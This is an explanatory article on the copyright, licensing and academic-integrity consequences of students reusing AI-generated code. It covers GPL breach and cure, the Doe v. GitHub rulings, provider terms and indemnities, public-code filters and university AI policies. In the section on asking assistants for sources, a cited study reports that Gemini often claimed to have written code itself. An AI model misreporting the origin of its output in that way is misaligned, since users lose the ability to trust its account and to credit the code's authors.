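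Whether submission counts as distribution makes little practical difference. If it does, the student owes duties only to the examiner. She would have to include the notices and the GPL's text and license the whole submission to the examiner under the GPL. She wouldn't have to publish anything, and the examiner could pass the code on but wouldn't have to.

Sharing with teammates is more likely to count as distribution. Each teammate receives a copy, usually keeps it, and uses it to build something, so an exception for teaching or examination is harder to rely on. GPLv3 lets people give code to others who modify it "exclusively for you", but this fits hired programmers better than equal partners in a group project. The team can avoid the question by keeping the notices and the licence file in its shared repository from the start.

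### What a breach leads to

Someone who ignores a licence's conditions copies without permission, and the owner can sue for infringement. The leading American case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Katzer's company had used files from an open-source model railway project without including the authors' names and other information that the licence required. The Federal Circuit held that these requirements were conditions of the permission, so violating them could be copyright infringement and not only a breach of contract.

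Breaking a promise in a licence can also support a contract claim, with different remedies. Courts outside the United States enforce open-source licences too. In February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay more than €600,000 for using a GPL-licensed library in breach of its terms. Orange had built the library into a system for the French government, a very different use from a student's portfolio.

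Under GPLv3, a violation ends the violator's permission, but section 8 allows two ways to get it back:

- If the violator stops, permission returns provisionally. It becomes permanent unless the owner gives notice of the violation within 60 days.
- If the owner gives notice, permission returns permanently as long as this is the violator's first GPLv3 notice from that owner and they fix the problem within 30 days of receiving it.

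If the student posts GPLv3 code under the MIT licence and receives the owner's first email on 10 May, she can restore her permission by fixing the problem before 9 June. She could put the project under the GPL with the right notices, or remove the code, including from the project's history. Section 8 restores permission but does not expressly cancel claims for the earlier period.

GPLv2 ends permission automatically when a user violates it, and has no procedure for restoring permission once the user fixes the problem. In 2017 Red Hat, Google, Facebook and IBM promised to give GPLv2 violators the same chance to fix violations that GPLv3 gives, and other companies later joined them. The promise covers only code whose copyright those companies own. CC BY-SA 4.0 restores permission automatically if the user fixes the problem within 30 days of discovering it. The MIT licence has no similar clause,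 but a copyright owner who complains about a missing notice will usually be satisfied once the user adds it.

### One GPL snippet in a 2,000-line project

A single GPL snippet does not automatically put a whole project under the GPL, though programmers sometimes call the licence "viral" and believe that it does. Only a copyright owner can license code. If 50 lines of the student's 2,000-line project come from a GPL library, the library's owner cannot, even under the GPL, license the student's own lines to anybody.

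She copied the 50 lines without permission when she posted the project under the MIT licence. She can release the combined project under the GPL, remove the lines, or ask the owner for different terms. If she replaces the lines with her own, she can license her code however she likes. The owner may still have a claim for the period when the lines were online, but the usual remedies are money and an order to stop.

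The belief has some basis, because anyone who keeps distributing the GPL lines as part of a program must license the whole program under the GPL. The student still keeps the copyright in what she wrote. She can offer her own files separately under the MIT licence, and others can then use those files on MIT terms while following the GPL for the combined program. If she releases a version under the GPL and later changes her mind, people who received that version keep their rights to it.

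A contract claim could produce a different remedy. In 2021 the Software Freedom Conservancy sued the television maker Vizio in California, asking the court to order the company to hand over source code under the GPL. The Conservancy sued as a buyer of Vizio's televisions, not as a copyright holder. Such an order would make a distributor provide the source code it had promised, but it would not automatically put code under the GPL.

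Some licences are incompatible. If one generated file matches code available only under GPLv2 and another matches GPLv3 code, the student can't combine them in one program and follow both licences, because each requires the whole program to be under its own terms. She has to remove one of the files or get permission from the owner of the code it matches.

### A separate law on missing notices

American law also protects copyright notices directly. Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 covers copyright management information (CMI), which means the author names, copyright notices and licence terms attached to a work. Subsection (b) prohibits intentionally removing or altering CMI without permission. It also prohibits distributing works or altered CMI while knowing that someone has removed or altered the CMI without permission.

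A distributor must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that the distribution will induce, enable, facilitate or conceal an infringement, as Skadden's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases* (2024) explains. The same requirement applies to someone who removes the information.

A programmer whose code is free may prefer a section 1202 claim to an ordinary infringement claim. A court can award $2,500 to $25,000 per violation without proof of loss, and trial courts have generally not required the owner to register the work. *Section 1202(b) and AI* (Crusey, 2025) notes that plaintiffs seldom used the provision until the recent lawsuits against AI developers.

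### *Doe v. GitHub*, from 2022 to 2024

The best-known lawsuit over generated code is a section 1202 case. According to *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case* (Mealey's), a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in a federal court in California in November 2022. They had published code on GitHub under open-source licences and objected that Copilot could reproduce it without their names, notices or licence terms. They hoped to represent every programmer in the same position.

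The programmers relied on section 1202 and breach of contract, along with many other claims, including fraud, negligence and violation of California's privacy law. They did not sue for copyright infringement, as the digital rights group EFF (2025) pointed out. Two likely reasons are that an infringement claim would have invited a fair use defence and that American works are subject to a registration requirement.

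According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the claims in the first ruling, in May 2023, but allowed the contract claims and the main section 1202(b) claims to proceed. Because none of the programmers had shown Copilot reproducing their own code, they could ask for an order against future copying but not for money.

The programmers then tested Copilot with the openings of their own files. *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarises what they reported. The programmer called Doe 2 entered the first few lines of a function licensed under GPLv3, and Copilot's continuation matched the original apart from "cosmetic" differences in wording. Doe 5 entered one complete software test and the name of the next, and Copilot reproduced the rest of the second test verbatim.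 Judge Tigar accepted that three of the five programmers could now seek damages, even though they had prompted the copying themselves.

In the same order, he dismissed the section 1202(b) claim because the output was not identical to the programmers' works, but he let them amend it once more. Their next complaint relied on two new arguments. They argued that Copilot must produce matches to public code because GitHub had introduced an optional filter to block them. They also cited a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which found that larger models memorise more.

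Tigar rejected both arguments on 24 June 2024, in the court's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024). A filter for matches doesn't make Copilot more likely to reproduce these programmers' code. Carlini and colleagues had found that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations", and the programmers conceded in their complaint that Copilot's suggestions were more often modified than verbatim. Tigar concluded that the programmers still had no example of an identical copy, and he dismissed the claim permanently.

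This was a demanding standard, since Copilot's verbatim copy of Doe 5's test did not satisfy it. It would also let a defendant escape section 1202 by changing a few words, and other judges had refused to require identical copies for similar reasons. Tigar acknowledged the disagreement in September 2024 in the *Order Granting Motion to Certify Order for Interlocutory Appeal* (2024). Courts in Texas and Nevada had found no such requirement in the DMCA, while several in California had applied one. Tigar paused the case and let the programmers take the question to the Ninth Circuit before trial. The law firm Venable (2024) described it as one of the first AI questions that a trial court had sent to an appeals court in this way.

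### The Ninth Circuit on removing information

In their opening brief on appeal, the programmers argued that section 1202 does not require identical copies, according to Mealey's *Coders Push Back On DMCA Identicality Ruling In AI Case* (2025). They added that even if it did, the companies had used exact copies to train their models and had removed the copyright management information from them.

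The judges heard the case on 11 February 2026 and asked about more than identical copies. According to Courthouse News' *AI companies urge Ninth Circuit to make copyright decisions clear*, Judge Eric Miller asked where the law should draw the line. The programmers' lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, replied that courts had been deciding for 250 years whether copying was substantial enough. GitHub's lawyer, Chris Cariello, argued that "stripping is an act" and that the programmers had to explain how it happened. Lisa Blatt, for OpenAI, asked the court to go beyond the question of identical copies and make clear that the DMCA creates no right to attribution.

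On 16 September 2026 the three judges upheld the dismissal. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) rejected GitHub's argument that the programmers had no right to sue, finding that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But he concluded that they had not described a violation. Section 1202(b)(1) prohibits removing or altering CMI, and by the programmers' own account Copilot predicts a likely continuation from statistical patterns. Its answers are therefore "new works that never contained that information", so nobody had removed it from a copy.

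Photocopying a page and cutting off the author's name removes copyright management information (CMI) from a copy. Writing a very similar page without a name may infringe copyright, but it doesn't remove anything, and the Ninth Circuit put Copilot in this second category.

The comparison is less convincing for memorised code. If a model reproduces an entire file except for the notice at the top, its output looks the same as the trimmed photocopy. The ruling requires facts showing removal or alteration, and "merely alleging that a similar or derivative work does not include the CMI" is insufficient. But CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. A future plaintiff with better evidence of how the notice disappeared could bring a similar claim.

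The court did not decide whether the companies removed CMI while preparing or training their models. This was the programmers' "input" theory, as opposed to their "output" theory about Copilot's answers. At the hearing, Panuccio had said that the companies trained the programs "to ignore or remove the CMI". The judges treated the input theory as forfeited, meaning the programmers could no longer argue it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not given the court enough notice that they wished to pursue it.

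Other plaintiffs can still raise the input theory. In November 2024 a federal judge in New York allowed the news organisation The Intercept to pursue a section 1202(b)(1) claim against OpenAI over the removal of copyright management information from articles used in training. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported GitHub's side, overstates the result with its headline that the Ninth Circuit "saves AI Training", because the court ruled on neither the input theory nor fair use.

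### What remains of the lawsuit

Two contract claims remain, and they return to Judge Tigar. In the first, the programmers accuse all the defendants of breaking eleven open-source licences that GitHub suggests to its users. They say each licence requires attribution, a copyright notice and the licence terms. In the second, they accuse only GitHub of selling licensed material.

In 2024, OpenAI argued that these requirements are conditions of a copyright permission, and that breaking them therefore cannot be a breach of contract. Tigar let the contract claim continue. The programmers must still prove that a contract existed, that Copilot's output broke it, and that this harmed them. The harm will be hard to value in money because the code was free. The companies may also argue that Copilot never distributed a copy of the licensed code, citing the Ninth Circuit's description of the output as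 "new works".

The ruling may not have been final in early December 2026. Under the federal rules, the programmers had 14 days to request a rehearing, unless the court allowed more time, and 90 days, until 15 December 2026, to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. A timely rehearing request would postpone the Supreme Court deadline.

PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic, another AI company, told another California judge about the decision the day after it was issued, in a lawsuit music publishers brought over song lyrics. Both sides had asked that judge to decide important parts of the case without a trial, and a hearing was set for 21 October.

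### Credit as the price of free code

The programmers who sued ask for attribution in return for the use of their code. If Copilot supplies that code without their names and licence terms, its user benefits without learning that they wanted attribution.

EFF's *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) calls the ruling a "big win" for programmers and internet users because the court refused to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability. EFF had argued in 2025 that section 1202 applies when someone removes CMI from an existing work, not when a new work lacks it. Under the broader reading, even a programmer who has never used a model might have to work out whose name belongs on a function she writes if it resembles one she once read.

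EFF's reading of "remove" is the better one, at least for output that only resembles existing code. But it helps little when a model has memorised an author's file. The author can still sue for infringement or breach of contract, though neither claim is easy for someone who gives code away.

### A student who publishes matching code

Section 1202 is unlikely to affect a student who pastes in a bare cache class without knowing that it matches existing code, because liability depends on knowledge. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, she can now also argue that the generated class never had a notice to remove.

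That argument is much weaker if the model's answer began like this and she deleted the first two lines:

```python
# Copyright (c) 2017 Example Author
# SPDX-License-Identifier: GPL-3.0-or-later
class ShelfCache:
```

The second comment is a standard label for the licence. If the class below it reproduces the author's code, deleting the two lines looks a lot like removing CMI from a copy. The author would still have to show that the student knew, or had reason to know, that this would help or hide an infringement. A student who was tidying up comments may not have known, but one who deleted the label to hide the GPL from an employer would have trouble denying it.

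An email from the code's author would also change the student's position, because she would then know whose code it is. If she left it online under her own name, she could face a claim under section 1202(a), which prohibits knowingly providing false copyright management information with the intent to cause or conceal infringement. Judge Tigar dismissed the programmers' 1202(a) claim against GitHub in 2023, but GitHub's tool left the author's name out, whereas the student would be keeping her own name on code she knows is someone else's.

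The ruling doesn't affect ordinary infringement claims against her, because a new work can still contain protected expression from an old one. It also doesn't excuse her from complying with the library's licence. Courts in other parts of the United States may read section 1202 differently, and other countries have their own rules on credit. In Germany, for example, section 13 of the Copyright Act gives authors a right to recognition of their authorship, so leaving out the author's name can violate that right even if nobody removed it from a copy.

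## What the tools' terms and filters protect against

If the student's cache class turns out to copy somebody's library, the company behind the tool will probably not defend her or pay her costs. Large providers offer this protection, called an indemnity, mostly to organisations that pay for the service. An individual student's contract leaves the risk with her. Some tools have a public-code filter, a setting that blocks or flags suggestions matching code in public repositories.

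### What a provider can hand over

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) govern personal ChatGPT accounts. As between the user and OpenAI, the user owns the output, and OpenAI assigns the user "all our right, title, and interest, if any" in it. The separate *Europe Terms of Use*, for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, contain the same wording.

The words "if any" mean that OpenAI transfers whatever rights it has without promising that it has any, much as a quitclaim deed transfers whatever claim someone has to a house. OpenAI doesn't hold the library author's copyright, so it can't transfer it, and its agreement with the student doesn't bind the author. If the class has no copyright, as is likely in the United States, there is nothing to transfer.

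The clause could matter more in Britain. If a court decided that the model's developer had made the "arrangements necessary" under section 9(3), the developer would be the first owner of the copyright. The clause would then pass it to the student, provided that online terms meet the formal requirements for a transfer.

OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output, and the rights it assigns to a user don't cover other users' output. If two classmates received the same cache class, each would own their copy as far as OpenAI is concerned, but neither could use the clause to stop the other from using the code.

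Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain a similar assignment, on condition that the user complies with the terms. GitHub asserts no ownership of Copilot's suggestions under its older Copilot terms, according to *Code and Suggestion Ownership*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. GitHub's *Customer Terms* state that those terms now cover only Business and Enterprise licences bought directly from GitHub before 5 March 2026, and that newer purchases fall under its Generative AI Services Terms. Google's general terms of May 2024 state that it "won't claim ownership" of original content its services generate.

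In the table, "not ruled out" means that the provider makes no promise of unique output.

| Tool and plan | Date of terms | Who owns the output | Similar output for others | What the provider warrants | Who gets an indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | 1 January 2026 | The user | Possible | Nothing ("as is") | Nobody |
| ChatGPT Edu and Enterprise, OpenAI API | 13 November 2026 (service terms) | The customer | Possible | Customer must check the output | The customer, with six exclusions |
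| Claude, personal | 8 October 2025 | The user, as far as Anthropic had rights | Not ruled out | Nothing ("as is") | Anthropic, from the user |
| Claude for Education and Work, Anthropic API | Text of November 2026 | The customer | Not ruled out | Output "as is" | The customer, for paid use |
| GitHub Copilot, personal | 27 April 2026 | GitHub claimed none in earlier terms | Not ruled out | Nothing ("as is") | No indemnity for the user |
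| GitHub Copilot Business and Enterprise | Older terms, for licences before 5 March 2026 | GitHub claims none | Not ruled out | Customer stays responsible for its code | The customer, if the filter blocks matches |
| Gemini, personal | 22 May 2024 | Google claims none | Not ruled out | Reasonable skill and care | No indemnity for the user |
| Google Cloud's AI services | October 2023 (indemnity) | Google claims none | Not ruled out | No promise of non-infringement | The customer, for listed services |

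### Who the indemnities cover

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) indemnify a university that buys ChatGPT Edu against claims that its use or distribution of output infringes someone's intellectual property. The university is the customer, and the student is only an "End User", so if the library's owner sued her personally over her GitHub page, she would have trouble showing that OpenAI had promised to indemnify her.

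Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer similar protection and also cover the customer's "personnel, successors, and assigns". According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), these terms apply to Claude for Education but not to the Free, Pro or Max plans. A paid research assistant might count as personnel, but an ordinary undergraduate probably doesn't.

The exclusions narrow the protection further. OpenAI withdraws it in six situations:

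- The customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing or likely to infringe.
- They disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant citation, filtering or safety feature.
- Someone modified the output, transformed it, or combined it with products or services from elsewhere.
- They had no right to use the input that produced it.
- The claim concerns trademarks or related rights.
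- The output came from a third party's offering.

Read literally, the exclusion for modified output is very broad. Renaming `items` to `results` is a modification. Even a student who changes nothing has arguably combined the output with someone else's product if she runs it with other libraries. Anthropic's wording is better for the customer on this point because it excludes modified and combined output only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the modification or combination. If 50 lines were already copied from a library before she renamed anything, the owner's claim arises from those lines, so the new name shouldn't matter.

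A student on a personal plan may have to indemnify the provider. Anthropic requires consumer users to cover its losses from their use of the service, as far as local law allows, while OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations. Both companies also cap their liability to a user at $100 or the user's recent payments (the last 12 months for OpenAI, six for Anthropic), whichever is greater. Lecturers who use the free ChatGPT for Teachers to write starter code are in a similar position, because OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) provide output "as is" and include no indemnity.

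Microsoft's *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code* explains that Copilot's indemnity comes with the Business and Enterprise plans. To qualify, the organisation must set the public-code filter to block matches. A student with a personal account, free or paid, therefore has no indemnity even with the filter on. In 2025 GitHub extended the protection to preview features for customers with volume licences, but its *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) notes that nothing changed for individual users. OpenAI excludes beta services from its indemnity.

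In October 2023, Google announced an indemnity for output generated by listed business services. Customers lose it if they infringe on purpose, and Google expects them to use tools such as source citations. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Google among the providers that offer such protection and says it generally doesn't cover free versions. A university with an education edition of Gemini would have to check whether Google lists that edition.

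Even a valid indemnity only covers the cost of a claim. It doesn't license the library's code, so the student would still have to take the file down or follow the licence. OpenAI also warns that code from its tools "may be subject to third party licenses", including open-source ones. GitHub's *Terms of Service* require anyone who posts content they did not create to have the right to post it and to comply with its licence. When the student adds the generated file to a repository with an MIT notice, she also confirms to GitHub that she has the right to license it under MIT.

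### Presenting the output as human work

A ChatGPT user may own the output, but OpenAI forbids users to "represent that Output was human-generated when it was not". A student who pastes in the cache class and signs a declaration that she wrote all the code herself probably breaks this rule. If her course allows undisclosed help and she signs nothing, it is harder to find a false statement.

Anthropic's rule applies more directly to coursework. Under its *Usage Policy*, users may not "plagiarize or submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution", which is listed among fraudulent and abusive practices. The version in force dates from 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The wording leaves it unclear whether a student needs both permission and attribution or only one. A student who credits Claude in a course that bans models has given attribution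 but lacks permission. The safer reading is that she needs whatever her course requires.

These clauses add little to a misconduct case. The university is not a party to a student's personal contract with OpenAI or Anthropic, and it can apply its own rules without the provider's help. The provider can suspend the student's account.

### How a public-code filter works

Before the student sees a suggestion, Copilot's filter checks it, along with some of the surrounding code, for matches in an index of public GitHub repositories. GitHub's documentation has given the length of the text compared as about 150 characters, ignoring spaces. The cache's `get` method has only 105, so it is too short to trigger a match by itself. The insertion sort shown earlier has just over 150.

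GitHub says the feature either blocks the match or annotates it with its source and licence, depending on a setting. GitHub introduced the annotation, called code referencing, as a private beta in August 2023 (GitHub, 2023). If the student allows matches, GitHub says, the editor shows her the matching code, the file that contains it and any licence detected in that repository. The search has to cover billions of files in 10 to 20 milliseconds.

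No program can compare a suggestion with every file in that time. A common solution is fingerprinting, in which the system cuts code into short overlapping runs of tokens and stores a number computed from each run. It then only has to look up the numbers for the new code. GitHub may do this differently in detail, but a small example shows why names matter. Take one line from the cache and a renamed version:

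```python
value = self.items.pop(key)
v = self.store.pop(k)
```

The first line has ten tokens, counting dots and brackets, and so six overlapping runs of five. Each run contains `value`, `items` or `key`, so changing those three names changes all six fingerprints, and a lookup finds nothing. A system could replace every name with a placeholder before it computes the fingerprints. That would catch the renamed line, but it would also produce more chance matches between ordinary pieces of code.

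Allowing matches with code referencing is often more useful to a student than blocking them, because she still gets the suggestion and can see from the reference whose copyright notice to keep. An organisation with a Copilot indemnity has a reason to block matches, because its protection depends on doing so.

### What the filter misses

The filter's most obvious gap is renamed code. GitHub has said that the filter also detects near matches, so one changed name may not defeat it, but a model that changes names throughout a function could still get past a text comparison. The filter can also miss short passages. A distinctive 60-character comment might be good evidence of copying, but it is well below the length the filter compares.

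The index covers only public code on GitHub, so it omits private repositories, other hosting sites and textbook code unless somebody has also posted that code publicly on GitHub. GitHub has said it refreshes the index every few months, so recent code may be missing too. A reference can also give the wrong licence because of licence laundering.

Coding agents are a bigger problem because they write whole files, and some of their work never appears as a suggestion in the editor. Microsoft says that duplicate detection does not apply to every Copilot feature. In 2025 GitHub warned that its coding agent, which works on a task in the background, could produce code matching public code even with the setting on "Block". The filter also doesn't check code that a student copies from ChatGPT or Claude in a browser, because it is part of Copilot. Other developers can build the same kind of check into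 their own products, since GitHub has made its code referencing service available through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

The filter also doesn't check whether code is protected by copyright, so it may block the insertion sort and let through a renamed version of the knitting parser.

### Asking the assistant for its sources

A student could ask the assistant where the code came from. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* tested this in 2025 with Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a general chatbot separate from GitHub Copilot. The researchers began with 99 short programming requests, such as "parse command line arguments", in six languages. They kept the 278 combinations of request and language for which they knew a solution existed online. After discarding trivial answers, they had about 175 tasks for each assistant.

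Two people then checked every link to see whether the page was relevant to the request and whether its code was likely to be the source of the generated code, paying particular attention to names and fixed values.

| | Bing Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with non-trivial code | 175 | 173 |
| Links examined | 1,006 | 514 |
| Python links relevant to the request | 55% | 24% |
| Tasks with at least one link to a likely source | 115 (66%) | 11 (6%) |

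The last row is calculated from the paper's results for each language. According to the paper's abstract, 66% of Bing Copilot's links were relevant, but the share was below 62% in each of the six languages, so the 66% seems to be a share of tasks rather than links.

Bing Copilot did fairly well, but users would have to do a lot of sorting through its links. It typically gave four to six links per task, and 23 of its Python links led to Getty Images, a stock photo site. In 27% of the Python tasks, more than one page contained a likely source, so the student would have to work out which came first. Gemini often gave no links until the researchers asked for more information about the code. When they asked for its "sources", it often replied that it had written the code itself.

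Even a good link doesn't show where the model learned the code, because the assistants find links after writing the answer, probably through a web search, and may find a page that merely resembles the code. One match was much more convincing because Bing Copilot's code contained the address of a tutorial on the site GeeksforGeeks, and one of Copilot's links led to identical code on that site. Both assistants have changed since, so the percentages are a poor guide to current versions, but code is still difficult to trace after the fact.

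### CodeGenLink

Some of the same researchers built a tool that removes the irrelevant links. *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code that works with GitHub Copilot. The student selects a function, and a model with web search looks for pages with similar code. The extension extracts the code from those pages. A clone detector measures how much of her function matches that code, even after renaming, and a second measure compares the words in both. She sees only the links that score above a threshold she has chosen, along with any licence the tool can find.

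The test covered 201 Java and Python tasks. The web search returned 541 links, of which the reviewers considered only 43 highly relevant. These belonged to 37 generated snippets, so the search found no convincing source for more than four-fifths of the tasks. The filtering worked well, though. With the clone detector's threshold at 0.5, about nine in ten of the links it kept were good, and at 0.8 all of them were. Comparing words was less reliable. On the first 101 tasks, 58% to 81% of the links it kept were good.

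These figures measure precision, the share of displayed links that are correct. Bifolco and colleagues could not measure recall, the share of true sources that the tool finds, because nobody has a list of the true sources. Recall matters more to a student worried about a missed match.

CodeGenLink found a licence for 240 of the 541 links, and 223 of those licences were correct. Most of the errors came from pages where the licence covered the website's text and not the code. The tool also treats all Stack Overflow code as CC BY-SA 4.0, which is wrong for older posts. It can't detect whether a model wrote the code on the web, so a linked source may be AI output that another student posted.

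### Checking one function by hand

A student can do a basic check without installing anything, and `read_stitch` from the knitting parser is a good function to try it on. She should first save the model's unedited answer with the prompt and the date. Then she should pick out the parts that another programmer would be least likely to write by chance, such as a comment, an error message or an unusual expression, rather than a common line like `return value`.

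GitHub's code search accepts exact phrases and also patterns, which it calls regular expressions. She could run these two searches:

```text
"only a knit seen from behind"
/\w+\[0\], int\(\w+\[1:\] or 1\)/ language:python
```

The first looks for the comment. The second looks for the expression that splits `k2` into a letter and a number, and it still works if somebody has renamed `word`. She should also search the web for the comment, because GitHub's search doesn't cover other sites.

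If she finds a match, she should compare the whole file with hers, then look for a notice at the top and a licence in the repository. The file's history shows when the code first appeared there. A file from before the model's release is a plausible source, while one from last month may have come from the same model. If several repositories contain the code, the earliest copy is the best place to look for the original author. She can then keep the notice and follow the licence, or rewrite the function from the notation's rules without copying the file.

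Finding nothing is mildly reassuring. The saved searches would help her argue that she had no reason to suspect copying, which can reduce damages in the United States. But the original could be in a private repository, on a page the search engine has not indexed, or in another programming language. A model could also have kept a library's structure while changing every phrase she searched for. The search covers only one function, leaving the rest of the 60 lines unchecked.

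## How universities treat AI-written code handed in unedited

When the student submits her cache class for credit, the university is concerned with whether she wrote it herself or had help that was permitted and that she disclosed. Individual courses set most of the rules, so the same 60 lines can be misconduct in one course and acceptable in another.

### The same 60 lines under different policies

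The school of computer science at Acadia University in Canada treats generated code as plagiarism unless the syllabus or assignment specifically allows it. Under the university's *Academic Integrity Policy*, crediting ChatGPT in a comment would not excuse a student who used generated code without permission.

Swarthmore College's *Academic Integrity and AI*, a policy for a computer science course in autumn 2025, treats any use of ChatGPT or Copilot as "unauthorized collaboration with an outside source". A student who handed in AI-written code would be in the same position as if a friend had written it for her. The penalties come from a faculty handbook passage about plagiarism. A student fails the course for a first offence, with suspension where appropriate, and is normally expelled for a second.

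A networking course at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah restricts how AI-generated code gets into a project. Under BYU's *AI Policy*, students may not paste generated code or let an agent edit their files, but they may ask for explanations and pseudocode and use Copilot's autocomplete. The policy also requires that "All final code must be written manually by the student". This is hard to reconcile with autocomplete, since Copilot can suggest a whole method that the student accepts by pressing Tab. A student could assemble much of the cache class this way.

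Georgia Tech's online master's course CS 6035 is stricter and bans AI "in any form", including for brainstorming and debugging. Students get a zero on the assignment for a first violation and an F in the course for a second. After a third, staff refer them to the Office of Student Integrity. The course page says there are "no warnings or appeals" but also describes a university hearing process, so an accused student would have to ask which applies.

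The computer science department at Pomona College in California is piloting a four-tier system for AI use in autumn 2026. Tier 0 forbids AI, and Tier 1 leaves the details to the syllabus. Tier 2 allows any use with attribution. If a tool played a significant role, students credit it as they would credit a lab partner in a publication. Tier 3 does not require attribution. The department treats generated "text and images" in that tier as the student's own work, and presumably counts code as text.

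| Policy | Pasted without disclosure | Pasted and disclosed | Copilot autocomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acadia University, default | Plagiarism | Plagiarism | Plagiarism |
| Swarthmore College | Unauthorised collaboration | Unauthorised collaboration | Unauthorised collaboration |
| BYU | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Georgia Tech | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Pomona College, Tier 2 | Violation | Allowed | Allowed, with credit if significant |
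| Pomona College, Tier 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A syllabus that doesn't mention AI can mean that AI is allowed or that it is forbidden, depending on the institution. In *Silent on Code?*, Ho, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the public guidance of 27 Canadian institutions. Eight of the 13 polytechnics forbid AI unless the instructor permits it, compared with four of the 14 research universities. Nine of the universities set no default and leave the decision to the instructor. Stony Brook University's *Department of Computer Science Policies for Using Generative AI* (2024) require permission from both the instructor and the programme director for undergraduate classes.

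Instructors may be more lenient than these defaults. In *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (2026), 83.3% of the teachers who described their policy allowed AI for designated tasks if students disclosed it, and the rest banned it. But judging by the percentages, only about a dozen teachers appear to have answered.

### Rules in Europe

Computer scientists at the University of Cambridge do not want to ban tools that do not harm learning, but they warn students that supervisors, who teach in small groups, would rather receive no work than AI-generated work. A University of Vienna course page from winter 2025, *AI Usage in Coding Assignments*, permits coding assistants if students use them carefully and transparently. A software course at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) discourages Copilot because its students are still learning to program.

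The University of Bologna's *Use cases of generative artificial intelligence in preparing student work* requires students to cite generated code unless it only supports the work, such as a script that draws a chart for a paper. The cache class is the assignment itself, so the student would have to cite it, after checking that her teacher allows generated code.

German universities treat unauthorised use of AI as deception. Hochschule Stralsund (2026) says it "misrepresents the independent nature of the work". Even where an examiner permits AI, the student's own contribution must remain recognisable, which would be a problem for someone who submits only the 60 generated lines. In February 2026 the Administrative Court of Kassel upheld a university's decision to bar two students from retaking exams, according to the OECD's *German Court Upholds Student Exclusion for Unauthorized AI Use in Exams*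 (2026). The students had used AI in written papers, not in code.

In December 2025, the Hamburg Administrative Court held that passing off AI text as one's own can be deception even without an explicit ban, according to heise online's *Court*. The case concerned a ninth-grader's reading log and was decided in urgent proceedings, so its weight for university programming courses is uncertain.

In England and Wales, the closest thing to national guidance comes from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints. The OIA applies its general principles for disciplinary procedures to AI cases, and accepts both separate AI policies and older misconduct rules that cover AI. Its *Casework note complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* supports teaching students about the rules, rather than punishing them, for minor or first cases. The OIA can examine whether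 a university treated a student fairly, but the university decides whether students may hand in unedited AI-written code.

### What to write in a disclosure

A comment such as `# made with ChatGPT` leaves the marker guessing whether the model fixed a typo or wrote the whole file. Kansas State University's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy*, for its computer science courses, gives sample citations with four parts: the tool, the prompt, the context the student supplied and how she used the result. For the cache class, a citation in that format could read:

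```text
Tool: OpenAI ChatGPT using GPT-5.2 (January 2026)
Prompt: "Write a Python cache class that drops the least
recently used result when it is full."
Context: No other files or text provided
Usage: I pasted all 60 lines into cache.py without changes.
I ran the course's tests, and they passed.
```

The prompt and context show how much of the design came from the student, who here supplied only the general idea. The last part matters most for unedited reuse because it shows the marker which lines she did not write.

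Austin Community College's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Policy* offers a sample comment stating that a tool inspired the function's structure and that the student verified and modified all the logic. A student who copied that comment above an unedited cache class would be making a false statement. The college allows generated snippets only if students modify and verify them, so an accurate comment would reveal a violation.

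Students can still break the rules when they cite unedited AI code in full. Kansas State labels assignments red, yellow or green. Red prohibits AI. Yellow and green both require citations, but only green allows students to submit the model's output directly, so the citation above would document a breach under yellow. Its context line can also show that a student used the assignment as a prompt. Pomona College's *Academic Honesty Policy* (2014), which the computer science department revised in January 2026, forbids this unless the course allows it.

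Ho and colleagues suggest that students disclose AI use where a programmer would look for it. Under their proposed wording, students would name the tool in a comment marking the AI-assisted code and briefly explain its use in the commit message, the note saved with each new version. This works better than a statement at the end of a report, which is easily separated from the code.

### Why some courses ask students to explain their code

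A disclosure shows where the cache class came from, but not whether the student understands it. At Kansas State, an instructor can ask for a real-time discussion of any submission, and a student who cannot clearly explain her work may be violating the policy. Stony Brook University expects students to be able to explain their solutions in a controlled setting, whether or not they used AI. Supervisors at Cambridge are more interested in how and why the code works than in whether it works.

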